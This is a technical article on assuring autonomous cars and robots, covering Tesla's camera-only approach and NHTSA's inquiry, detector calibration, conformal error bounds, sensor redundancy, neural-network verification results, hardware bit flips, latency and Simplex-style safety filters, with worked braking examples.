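Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reported at the time that experts saw fundamental hurdles in the plan. New India Abroad reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, holds that the cameras already supply enough information and that extracting it is "an AI problem". People drive with their eyes, which gives this view some support.

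According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo, Tesla's main rival, considers cameras alone reasonable for an assistance product or for a system that should roughly match human drivers. He objects that with weak sensing the safety curve "flattens out way too early" for a company that wants full autonomy and far better than human performance. Tesla's FSD is an assistance product, so cameras alone would be reasonable for it by that standard. But an assistance product depends on the driver taking over at the right moment, and EA26002 concerns whether drivers got the warning they needed to do so.

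Tesla also has a technical answer to glare. In the call transcribed in Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told an analyst who asked about sun, fog and dust that the cars use a "direct photon count". They read raw counts from the camera chip and skip the image processor, which washes out pictures taken towards the sun. Musk said the cars could therefore drive almost straight at the sun and see in fog slightly better than the average person.

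This is plausible for glare, because raw counts can preserve differences in brightness that ordinary image processing discards. They cannot restore detail in a pixel that has reached its maximum value, or recover light that fog scattered before it reached the lens. People also see poorly in fog, so matching human vision there is a modest target. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its tests of photon counting in reduced visibility, and to assess whether it would have helped in each crash.

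On the call, Musk also cited cost, estimating that a Tesla costs 20% to 25% as much as a Waymo car. A low price matters for safety as well as profit because a cheap system can go into many more cars, but the public benefits only if the system is safer than the driving it replaces.

### Calibrated confidence

A detector usually attaches a confidence to its output, such as "person, 90%". The detector is calibrated if these numbers match the frequencies, so that about 90 of every 100 detections with 90% confidence are correct. (Engineers also calibrate a sensor by adjusting its readings against a known reference, which is a different task.) A common measure of miscalibration sorts the detections into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size. Suppose 600 detections have an average confidence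 of 95% and are right 93% of the time, while 400 have an average confidence of 70% and are right 60% of the time. The calibration error is

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%.

Overconfidence is often easy to reduce. For a yes-or-no question, the network converts a raw score z to a confidence using the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Engineers can first divide z by a constant T, chosen so that the confidences fit a separate set of labelled examples. If z = 4 and T = 2, this correction lowers the confidence from 98% to 88%. The correction does not change how the detections rank by confidence, so the confidences better reflect how often the detector is wrong, but the detector is no better at finding people.

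A well-calibrated detector can still be useless. If 2% of pictures contain a person, a detector that assigns every picture a 2% chance of containing one is perfectly calibrated. Calibration also holds only on average over the examples that engineers used to check it. A detector that was right 90% of the time at 90% confidence in clear weather may be right far less often in fog while still giving 90% confidence.

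### A bound from 99 errors

Conformal prediction puts a limit on the error without relying on the network's own confidence or on any assumption about how the errors are distributed. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, give the basic rule. Engineers take N situations in which they know the true answer and which played no part in training. They record the size of the error in each and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For an error level α, the bound is the error in position

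⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean "round up".

In the braking example, suppose engineers measure 99 errors in the car's distance estimates and choose an error level of 5%. The bound is then the 95th smallest error, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. If that error is 2 m, a new distance estimate is within 2 m of the truth with at least 95% probability, provided the new situation resembles those in which the errors were measured.

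To prove this, we combine the new error with the 99 old ones and sort all 100 from smallest to largest. If nothing distinguishes the new situation from the old ones, every order of the 100 errors is equally likely, a condition called exchangeability. The new error is then equally likely to hold any of the 100 places, so with a probability of 95% it is among the first 95 and no larger than the 95th smallest old error. The proof does not depend on how the network works, so the method suits learned components that nobody can inspect.

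In the illustration, the car had 3.75 m to spare. If the true distance may be 2 m shorter than the estimate, only 1.75 m remains to allow for computation delays and weak brakes, and the car covers that distance in 0.12 s at 15 m/s.

The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets, and about one in twenty sets of 99 errors gives a bound that covers less than 91% of new errors. Higher confidence requires more data. At an error level of 0.1%, the rule needs at least 999 measured errors, and at one in a million it needs at least 999,999. With fewer, the position lies beyond the end of the list, so there is no finite bound.

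A bound that holds 95% of the time on average can also fail often in some conditions. If 94 of the 99 calibration errors come from daylight and five from dusk, and dusk errors are always larger than daylight errors, then the 95th smallest error is the smallest dusk error. The bound always holds in daylight but holds only about one time in six at dusk, because a new dusk error is within the bound only if it is smaller than all five old ones. The 95% is still correct for a car that meets dusk as rarely as the calibration set did, but it offers little protection to a pedestrian at dusk.

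Perception errors vary with the state of the system. Motion blur, for example, is worse at high speed. Waite and colleagues therefore divide the possible states into M regions and calculate a separate error bound for each. Each bound may fail with probability at most α/M, so the chance that any of them fails is at most α. They use only the largest error in each region from each run, so the guarantee covers the whole run rather than a single moment. More regions make each bound fit better but require more data. With α at 5%, one region needs at least 19 runs and two need at least 39. Waite and colleagues tested the method on a standard simulated problem in which a car has to climb a hill, and used the bounds in proofs about the whole control loop.

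None of these bounds covers a person the detector misses altogether, because there is then no distance estimate and so no error to bound. In several of the crashes NHTSA investigated, the system never detected the vehicle ahead or lost track of it. A bound on distance errors would have held in such a case without protecting anyone, so engineers need separate evidence on how often the detector misses.

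### When new conditions differ from the old

Suppose the engineers measured their 99 errors in clear weather and the car then drives into fog that doubles every error. The 2 m bound now holds only where the error in clear weather would have been 1 m or less. If 70 of the 99 errors were that small, the bound holds about 70% of the time in fog, while the software still reports 95%.

When conditions change, the probability that an error bound holds can fall by at most D, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any one event. A bound that holds with probability 95% in the old conditions therefore holds with probability at least 95% − D in the new ones. But estimating D requires data from the new conditions, and anyone with enough of that data could calculate a new bound directly.

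Another option is for the car to watch for the change while driving, by counting how often its errors exceed the bound once true distances become available. It can get some of these distances late, by comparing an estimate made from far away with a later one made from close up. If the bound holds 95% of the time, two or three of 50 independent errors should exceed it, and eight or more would do so only about once in 300 such batches. At ten estimates a second, 50 estimates take five seconds, in which the car in the illustration covers 75 m. The real wait would be longer, because successive estimates are not independent. The count also leaves out anyone the detector never finds.

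Software can give a faster warning by checking the input itself and flagging unfamiliar images. Ranjbar and colleagues divide such methods into three families. Reconstruction methods train a network to compress and rebuild ordinary images, then raise an alarm when an image is rebuilt poorly. They can miss thick fog, because a uniform grey image is easy to rebuild. Prediction methods compare sensor data with a prediction made a moment earlier. They might catch a vehicle that vanishes from one frame to the next, but they would have no prediction for one that the system had never detected. Confidence methods flag detector outputs with low confidence, so they miss errors made with high confidence.

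The conformal rule can set the alarm threshold for any family of detectors. If the threshold is the 95th smallest of 99 unfamiliarity scores from ordinary driving, at most 5% of ordinary pictures will set off the alarm. This guarantee covers only false alarms and puts no bound on the proportion of foggy pictures that the detector misses. Lowering the threshold catches more fog but also causes more false alarms, which soon become intolerable. A detector that checks ten pictures a second and wrongly flags 1% of them raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks about this trade-off, including what changes Tesla made to reduce needless braking in poor visibility and whether they affected the rate of missed detections.

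Recent results are more encouraging on easier data. The 2026 overview by Ranjbar and colleagues reports on INDRA, a reconstruction method that looks for intrusions in the messages between a car's computers. INDRA detected more than 80% of attacks in many test scenarios, with a false alarm rate below 1%. TENET, a later system with a far smaller network, missed about a third fewer attacks than INDRA. These rates may not carry over to cameras, because street scenes lack the regular patterns of messages inside a car. Ranjbar and colleagues list poor performance in unseen conditions among the open problems of machine learning, and a learned detector of unfamiliar inputs can have the same weakness.

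The clearest recent evidence from public roads is NHTSA's 2026 finding that Tesla's degradation detector gave late warnings or none. Because the investigation started from crashes, it missed the occasions when the detector warned a driver in time, so nobody outside Tesla can work out what proportion of degraded conditions it catches.

### What a second sensor adds

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), its cars use lidar to capture the shape of the surroundings, cameras to read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar to track speed and to work through heavy rain, fog and dust. Waymo concludes from its mileage that cameras alone are not enough for safe driving at scale, but the post reports no comparison with a sensor type removed. Waymo's low crash rates are for the whole system, which uses detailed maps and runs in selected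 cities, so they cannot show how much worse the cars would do with fewer kinds of sensor.

The usual argument for redundancy is multiplication. If two sensors each miss one person in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. Rain spoils this calculation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it rains heavily during 1% of a car's encounters with people. A camera and a lidar each miss one person in ten in the rain and one in 10,000 in the dry. Each sensor's overall miss rate is

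0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011,

and multiplying this by itself gives 1.2 joint misses per million encounters. But the two sensors are in the same rain at the same time. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, the rate at which both miss is

0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.0001² ≈ 0.0001,

or 100 per million, about 80 times the first answer. Nearly all of these joint misses happen in the rain. This is a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent safeguards fail for one shared reason.

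Sensors that work on different physical principles are less likely to be degraded by the same conditions. Cameras and lidar both use light, so fog weakens both. Radar waves are thousands of times longer and pass through fog with little loss, but radar gives a coarser picture and can have trouble separating a stationary object from its background. In thick fog, a car with all three sensors may therefore depend mainly on radar, the least detailed of them.

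Networks that use different sensors can still make correlated errors if they share training data. If labellers marked a person carrying a large board as an object, the camera and lidar networks may both learn that mistake. Adding another sensor also does not help when the software misinterprets what the sensors detect. In the fatal Uber crash of 2018, the sensors detected the pedestrian, but the software kept changing its classification. Waymo now prefers a few large models to many specialised ones, and uses automatic tools to label its data. A large model can combine a faint shape in the camera image with a faint radar echo, which separate networks might each dismiss. However, an error in the model or the labels can affect how the car interprets several sensors at once.

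Engineers can't easily measure this dependence from driving logs. Suppose the logs contain 9,800 people detected by both camera and lidar, 110 detected only by the camera and 90 only by the lidar. If the misses are independent, both sensors should have missed about one person (110 × 90/9,800). If rain or shared training data link the misses, the number could be 50, and the logs would look the same because they omit anyone both sensors missed. Finding those people requires another source of ground truth, such as a test track or human reviewers with better recordings.

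Musk argues that extra sensors make a car less safe. In a post that Futurism and Electrek (2025) quote, he blames "sensor contention" for increased risk and asks, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" Combining sensors does involve a tradeoff. A car that brakes when either sensor reports a person misses fewer people, but it responds to the false alarms of both, and needless hard braking can cause a rear-end crash. A car that brakes only when both agree has fewer false alarms but misses more people. Designers have to decide in advance how the car will handle disagreements, perhaps by giving radar more weight in fog, and they can get it wrong.

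Removing the radar ends its disagreement with the camera, but the camera may still be wrong. The car can also use a disagreement to detect that at least one sensor has failed or reached a limit, and this information was missing or late in the crashes NHTSA reviewed. Electrek reports that Tesla engineers tried to persuade Musk to keep radar. In its letter, NHTSA requests everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras alone. The title is suggestive, but the document's findings cannot be inferred from it.

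In *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection*, a recall notice about restoring the software's check for a blocked side camera, Tesla argues that losing that camera posed no unreasonable risk because the other cameras' views overlap. This redundancy is a reasonable defence against mud on one lens, but fog reduces contrast in all the cameras at once, so they may well all miss the same obstacle.

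## Computation: proofs about neural networks, hardware errors and deadlines

The car in the illustration runs a program on a chip between the camera and the brakes. Its 0.5 s reaction depends on three claims about that computation: the network has the properties engineers claim it has, the hardware computes the network correctly, and the answer arrives in time. Evidence for one claim does little to support the others. A proof about a network cannot reveal a faulty memory chip, and the network can correctly detect a person too late to prevent an impact.

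### A proof by hand

Researchers most often try to prove a property called local robustness. A network is locally robust around an input x₀, with radius ε, if it gives the same answer for x₀ and for every input that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each of its numbers. In a picture, the numbers are pixel brightnesses, so robustness means that no small change to the pixels, accidental or malicious, alters the answer. Testing cannot establish this because there are too many possible changes to try. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and if each can rise by one step, fall by one step or stay the same, the number of variants has 1,466 digits.

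A network small enough to check by hand shows how a proof can cover every variant at once. This one is invented. It takes two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and has two hidden neurons. Each neuron ends in a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The network's score is h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5, and a score above zero means "person". For the picture (0.5, 0.5), h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the score is 0.5 and the answer is "person".

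To check robustness at radius 0.1, a verifier lets both pixels range from 0.4 to 0.6 and pushes these intervals through the network. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does h₁. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and the ReLU cuts off the negative half, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2. The lowest conceivable score combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂:

0.8 − 2 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1.

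This is below zero, so the intervals prove nothing, but they don't reveal a misclassified picture either. h₁ is 0.8 only when both pixels are at 0.4, and h₂ is 0.2 only when x₁ is at 0.6. No picture meets both conditions, but the intervals don't account for the two neurons sharing their inputs.

Branch-and-bound recovers the lost information by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ is no larger than x₂, then h₂ is zero and the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.3. If x₁ is larger, then h₂ equals x₁ − x₂ and the score is

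x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = 3x₂ − x₁ − 0.5,

which is at least 3 × 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The score is positive in both cases, so the network is robust at radius 0.1. At radius 0.15 it is not, and the verifier would return a counterexample such as (0.65, 0.35), which scores −0.1.

Only h₂ needed a split, because the input to h₁ is always positive. In a larger network, every neuron whose input can have either sign may double the number of cases, and 300 such neurons would give about 10⁹⁰. The best tools therefore postpone splitting by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. For z between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) never exceeds 0.5z + 0.1. Replacing h₂ with this line shows, without a split, that the score is at least 2x₂ − 0.7, which is at least 0.1. This bound happens to be exact, but over many layers the bounds become loose and the tool has to start splitting again.

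### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare such tools every year on the same problems, each of which consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for thirteen tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines line bounds with branch-and-bound. It settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, by proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. These are its results on five of the 24 problem sets:

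| Task of the network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advice to avoid aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Screening sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Reading traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying small pictures with a vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifying photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

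When researchers first posed the problems in the ACAS Xu row, solvers took days on some and never finished others. Three tools now solve all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN solves most of them in a few seconds.

The overall 94% is somewhat inflated by the sentence-screening problems, which make up almost a third of the total and involve a very small network. Without them the share falls to 91%. The VGG-16 result also needs careful interpretation, because the set has only 18 problems and their properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. Network size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, since the vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16 but had far more unsolved problems.

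The results for traffic-sign networks are the most worrying for cars. These networks classify between 82% and 96% of German test signs correctly, yet no tool proved robustness for any of the 45 problems, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for 36. The problem set closest to pedestrian detection uses a cut-down version of the object detector YOLO on 52-by-52-pixel pictures. The property to prove is that the detector still finds the same object, with enough confidence, in at least one of its boxes after any permitted change to the picture. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases.

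A verifier is a program and can be wrong. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verdict of "proved" is only as reliable as the tool that gives it. ACT returned "proved" for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the overall winner proved 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so all 200 counted as correct. But the team that set the problems had removed most pictures with known counterexamples, and it warns that the set may not expose unsound tools. Another set contains deliberately hidden counterexamples, and on it NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers and α,β-CROWN gave one. The runner-up, vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108 problems with no wrong answer in the main track. Ladner and colleagues suggest that, in the longer term, each tool be required to output a proof that a separate program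 can check.

These methods do not yet scale to the largest models used on robots. Vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements, have roughly 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, up to 58 times as many as VGG-16. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) see severe problems in verifying such models directly, both because of their scale and because their correct behavior is hard to specify. They would concentrate proofs on the parts of a system whose correct behavior can be specified.

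### Provably robust and still wrong

The proof shows only that the network gives the same answer for nearby pictures, whether or not that answer is correct. If the picture (0.5, 0.5) in the invented example shows an empty road, the network's answer of "person" is wrong, but the proof still holds. A network can also be provably robust around the answer "no person" for a picture with a person in it, which is a more dangerous mistake. For example, a network that answers "no person" for every picture is robust at every radius.

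Certified accuracy partly corrects this defect by counting only the test pictures that a network provably classifies correctly, both unaltered and under every permitted change. Calculating it requires each picture's true label, so it can be measured on a test set but does not guarantee a correct result for a new picture. One network in the competition report classifies 83.5% of small test pictures correctly, and its certified accuracy is 66.0% when each pixel may change by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels. Training networks to withstand changes of 8 levels greatly reduces their accuracy on unaltered pictures, to below 58%, and their certified accuracy is about 35%.

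Even a radius of 8 levels is small compared with the changes that weather causes in an image. Suppose a pedestrian is 100 levels darker than the background in clear air. In the fog described earlier, with 60 m visibility, only 22% of that contrast remains at 30 m. The pedestrian's pixels have shifted by 78 levels relative to the background, nearly ten times the radius of the proof.

Some problem sets use physical changes instead of arbitrary pixel changes. In one, a camera in a room shifts by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, and the best tools settle 99 of 100 problems. The car in the illustration travels that far in less than a microsecond. Zheng and colleagues conclude more generally that a verified property gives practical assurance only when engineers connect it to the requirements of the whole system. For a network that controls a machine, this means analysing the network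 together with the machine's motion, which belongs to the control layer.

### The same network on a different chip

Most verifiers analyse a network as if it were computed with exact real numbers, but chips round their results. Rounding hardly matters in the invented network, because the lowest score is 0.1 above the threshold and rounding errors in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic are around a ten-millionth. It matters when a score is close to a threshold, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline counterexample may be valid on one machine and invalid on another.

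Rounding errors grow when engineers compress a network to make it faster. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-HWBench*, compared the actions of vision-language-action (VLA) models before and after such steps. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Similarity to the 16-bit actions stayed at or above 0.998 with 8-bit weights and at or above 0.93, an angle of about 22 degrees, with 4-bit weights. Compiling one model into faster code, without retraining it, could flip a gripper command, so that the hand would open when it should close.

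Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *vla.cpp*, measured how such differences affect task success. Their software runs VLA models on many kinds of processor. The model GR00T-N1.7 completed 196 of 200 simulated tasks at 16 bits and 190 after compression to 4 bits. When they also compressed the part that processes images, it completed 195, although the numerical error was about the same. Differences this small may be due to chance, but numerical error on fixed inputs did not predict them. A related model, GR00T-N1.6, succeeded in 88% of tasks on their software and 99% on the original software, and they have not found the cause. A proof or test record therefore applies only to the exact version of the network that runs on the robot, and engineers need to check the network again after compressing or recompiling it.

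### Bit flips and silent data corruption

Hardware can also store or compute a wrong number. A particle of cosmic radiation may flip a bit in memory from 0 to 1, or a worn circuit may occasionally add incorrectly. If nothing reports the error and the program continues with the wrong number, engineers call it silent data corruption. According to Ranjbar and colleagues, making circuits smaller has sharply increased the rates of manufacturing defects and physical faults. Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a review of resilience in cyber-physical systems, describes attackers who deliberately cause errors by disturbing a chip's voltage or clock so that it skips instructions or bypasses a safety check.

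Engineers estimate the consequences by fault injection, which means flipping bits on purpose and counting how often the output changes. The invented network is small enough to do this for a whole weight. A 32-bit number consists of one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its size, and 23 fraction bits that set its exact value. The weight on h₁ is 1, and for the picture (0.5, 0.5) the score is this weight minus 0.5. Flipping each of its 32 bits in turn gives:

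- **Sign bit:** the weight becomes −1 and the score −1.5, so the network loses the person.
- **Exponent bits:** seven of the eight flips shrink the weight to 0.5 or less. The score is then zero or below, and the network loses the person. The eighth makes the weight infinite, and the answer remains "person".
- **Fraction bits:** the weight rises to at most 1.5, and the answer remains "person".

Eight of the 32 flips, or 25%, change the answer. None of the 32 flips in the weight of −2 on h₂ changes it, because h₂ is zero for this picture. Over the two weights the rate is 12.5%, but it would be different for another picture. A fault-injection rate therefore depends on the network, its number format and the inputs, so a tester cannot apply one detector's rate to another.

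Testers can't try every possible bit flip in a real network. VGG-16 stored in 32-bit numbers has 4.4 billion weight bits, and each would need testing on many images. Testers therefore inject a random sample of flips. If n flips cause no failures, the 3/n rule lets them conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

The dangerous failure rate is the fraction of injected flips that cause dangerous failures, multiplied by how often flips occur. In a hypothetical example, if a bit flip corrupts one of a chip's weights every 100,000 hours and 1 in 100 such flips makes the detector miss people, dangerous failures occur at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, ten times what ISO 26262 permits at its strictest level. A corrupted weight stays wrong until the program reloads it, whereas a flip in an intermediate calculation may affect only one image.

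Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each number and can repair a single flip, but it does not cover arithmetic mistakes. Running the calculation on two processors and comparing the results catches those, but uses roughly twice the resources. Rejecting impossible values takes fewer resources. In the invented network, every legitimate score lies between −1.5 and 1.5, so this check catches the infinite weight, which did no harm here, but misses all eight flips that made the network miss the person. Ranjbar and colleagues argue that fully protecting each layer separately takes too much power, chip area and time for most embedded systems, and they favour dividing the work between hardware, system software and application. This saves money, but each part then relies on the others to catch the errors it misses.

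### Latency and worst-case execution time

End-to-end latency is the time from an event in the world to the physical response. It includes more than the running time of the network. In the illustration, the car's 0.5 s might consist of up to 0.1 s until the camera takes its next picture, 0.2 s for detection and planning, and 0.2 s for pressure to build up in the brakes. If the computer is overloaded and drops three pictures in a row, at ten pictures a second, the delay rises to 0.8 s and the stopping distance becomes

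15 × 0.8 + 18.75 = 30.75 m.

The car uses up the 3.75 m margin and hits the person at 3 m/s (11 km/h), even though every output of the network may have been correct.

Critical software therefore needs a bound on its worst-case execution time, the longest time a program can take on given hardware over all inputs and starting conditions. Analysts can calculate an upper bound from the program's possible paths and a model of the processor. This works best on simple chips, because the running time on a modern chip also depends on what is in fast memory, which other programs are competing for the same resources, and whether the chip has slowed down to cool off. Analysts can instead time many runs and add a safety margin, but those runs may not include the worst case.

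Late results can also invalidate proofs made elsewhere. Bulusu describes a controller that is provably stable at its assumed sampling rate until an operating-system task overruns and silently pushes the delay past the limit assumed in the proof.

### How fast robot models run

Xu and colleagues timed 18 openly available VLA models on two small computers suited to robots. On the faster one, an Nvidia Jetson AGX Thor, the median time for one call ranged from 77 ms to 6.3 s. On the other, from AMD, it ranged from 114 ms to 17.9 s. The number of parameters explained at most 15% of the variation. The time depended mainly on how many steps a model performs one after another. The slowest model, VLA-0, writes its actions as 208 pieces of text, one at a time, while faster models refine a whole series of movements in a few passes.

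Better software can greatly shorten computation. On the Jetson, a combination of compilation, specialised code and 4-bit weights cut one call of π₀.₅ from 318 to 44 ms, and one call of GR00T N1.7 from 119 to 46 ms. The fastest code was available for only these two of the 18 models. If detection and planning must finish within 0.2 s, as in the braking illustration, π₀.₅ would typically miss the deadline before optimisation and meet it afterwards.

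These figures are medians of 20 to 100 calls and give little information about the worst case. Even if all 100 calls meet a deadline, up to 3% of later calls could miss it by the 3/n rule, or about one every three seconds at ten calls a second. Four of the 19 configurations generate an amount of text that depends on the scene, and their running times varied by 12% to 122% over 24 images from a single task. An engineer would have to bound the length of their text before bounding their running time.

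A system can also produce actions at a high rate and still react slowly. The simulated robot in these tests carries out one action every 50 ms, and 10 of the 19 configurations on the Jetson produce actions at least that fast. Some reach this rate by producing many actions per call. π₀.₅ produces 50, and the robot carries them all out, which takes 2.5 s, before the model takes in a new image. The final movements therefore respond to a scene more than 2.5 s old. The car in the illustration would travel 37.5 m in 2.5 s. This delay may be acceptable when the robot is handling a cup on a table, but a person can walk into the robot's reach in that time.

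Measurements on real machines vary just as widely. Nguyen and colleagues ran a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, with four combinations of processor and software, and the round trip from request to reply took between 111 and 3,653 ms. Their arm works on a tabletop and can wait for the next set of actions, but a drone can't. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) presents a model for drones that needs about 51 ms for a steering command on a Jetson AGX Orin, and 150 to 165 ms when it also describes the scene in words. The design gives the steering command the strict deadline and produces descriptions less often in the background, because describing every image would slow the steering to about six commands a second.

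### Keeping critical software apart

A car's computer may run the braking software, a learned detector and a music player on one chip, because separate chips cost more money and use more space and power. The less trusted programs can then disrupt the braking software by overwriting its memory or by occupying the processor when the braking software needs to run. Unless isolation prevents both, engineers have to verify the music player as strictly as the braking software.

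One approach uses a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that divides a computer into separate virtual machines. *Assurance and Security for AI CPS* (de Niz, 2022) presents a design in which the complex software runs in an untrusted virtual machine. A small enforcer, which can replace an unsafe command, runs under a verified hypervisor with its own protected memory and guaranteed processor time. The untrusted software must finish early enough to leave the enforcer its worst-case execution time before the deadline. For example, if detection and planning have a deadline of 0.2 s and the enforcer needs at most 0.02 s, the untrusted software gets 0.18 s. If it has produced no command by then, the enforcer issues its own. This design requires a known worst-case execution time for the enforcer but not for the neural network.

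This guarantees that some command goes out on time, but the quality of that command depends on what the enforcer can detect about the road without the network. The proof about the hypervisor also assumes that the chip executes it correctly, so a bit flip in the hypervisor's memory could break the separation.

A program with reserved processor time can still be slowed by programs that share other resources with it, such as memory. On both computers that Xu and colleagues tested, the main processor and the graphics processor use the same memory. On the Jetson, the stage that generates actions in optimised models is limited mainly by how fast the chip can read memory. If another program takes a third of the memory bandwidth, this stage could take about one and a half times as long, even if the other program never uses the graphics processor. Engineers therefore have to limit memory traffic as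 well, or measure latency alongside the permitted programs that slow the system most.

Ranjbar and colleagues warn that security measures can also cause missed deadlines, because encrypting the messages between a car's computers can overload small processors. They describe a method, SEDAN, that chooses encryption key lengths and the message schedule together at the design stage. In experiments with data from a Chevrolet Camaro, it met every safety-critical deadline.

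## Control: safe sets and safety filters

A command can reach the brakes on time and still be wrong. Suppose the car in the illustration is 20 m from the person and travelling at 15 m/s. It needs 26.25 m to stop, so no braking command can now prevent a collision. A monitor that checks only whether the car has hit something would not detect a problem until the impact.

### Safe now and safe to continue

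A safe set contains only states from which some available action can always keep the system out of harm. The set has to be invariant, which means that from any state inside it the controller has at least one action that keeps the system inside. The car's collision-free states do not form an invariant set, because they include the car 20 m away at 15 m/s. Subtracting the stopping distance from the distance d to the person gives a better test:

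h = d − 0.5v − v²/(2 × 6).

The safe set consists of all states in which h is zero or more. At 15 m/s, h is 3.75 m when the person is 30 m away and −6.25 m when the person is 20 m away. The set is invariant because full braking always raises h. During full braking, the braking distance shrinks as fast as the gap to the person, and the reaction distance, 0.5v, shrinks by 3 m each second.

A safety filter is software that changes or blocks a proposed action that would take the machine out of its safe set. The filter does not depend on how the action was generated, so it can check, for example, braking commands from a neural network that nobody can verify. Engineers have to size the safe set carefully, because a set that is too large includes states from which the machine cannot recover, and the filter interrupts harmless actions when the set is too small.

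### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture has an untrusted controller that performs well, a simple backup controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that selects which controller is active. The monitor and the backup together form the guard. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers first used the design to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. Zheng and colleagues now propose using it with learned controllers in general and setting the monitor's thresholds from test results.

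Under the usual switching rule, the monitor predicts the state that the proposed action would produce by the next check, and switches to the backup if the backup could not recover from that state. In the illustration, suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 s and the learned controller proposes to hold its speed. The car covers 1.5 m between checks, so the monitor accepts the proposal as long as the person is at least 27.75 m away. At the first check where the person is closer than that, the backup takes over and brakes at the full 6 m/s².

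Nesti and colleagues built a safety monitor for a pendulum that a motor balances upright. A neural network with 769 parameters controlled the pendulum, with a standard linear controller as backup. They calculated an ellipsoid of positions and speeds from which the backup could restore balance, and an index that runs from 0 at perfect balance to 1 at the ellipsoid's edge. When the network failed to steady the pendulum after a hard push, the backup took over until the index fell below 0.1. The monitor also checked for late outputs from the network. Computing the index took less than half a microsecond, while the round trip to the network took up to 3.98 ms of a 4 ms cycle.

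This guard tested the current state, not the predicted one, so a bad command could in principle carry the pendulum beyond recovery within one step. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this risk but accepted it because the processor had little time to spare and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region. They also ran simulations that started at the ellipsoid's edge and varied the pendulum's parameters by 5%. The backup recovered every time, although they don't consider this sampling a guarantee.

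For a wheeled rover in a corridor, they found no convenient equation for the recoverable region, so they defined zones around obstacles instead. The guard measured distances with lidar, capped the speed at 1.5 m/s and then 1 m/s as the rover came closer, and stopped it in the innermost zone. They set the caps by experiment because the wheels slid on the floor. When a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands, the rover weaved more, but the caps limited its speed and it finished the 20 m course without an emergency stop. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the guard commanded a stop within one 100 ms lidar cycle. These few runs show that the mechanism works, but there are too few to estimate a failure rate.

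### Control barrier functions

The Simplex monitor either accepts the learned controller's action or replaces it. A filter with a control barrier function can adjust the action by as little as necessary. The function h measures how far the system is inside its safe set, and the filter requires that h never fall faster than some multiple α of its present value:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh.

Near the edge of the set, h is small and can fall only slowly. At the edge it cannot fall at all, so the system can approach the edge but not cross it. The function h qualifies as a barrier function only if the system has an action that meets this condition in every state of the safe set.

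In the braking illustration, take α as 1 per second. If the car brakes at a, its speed falls by a each second and h changes at a rate of

−v + a(0.5 + v/6).

At 15 m/s this is −15 + 3a. With the person 30 m away, h is 3.75 m and may fall by at most 3.75 m/s, so

−15 + 3a ≥ −3.75, which gives a ≥ 3.75 m/s².

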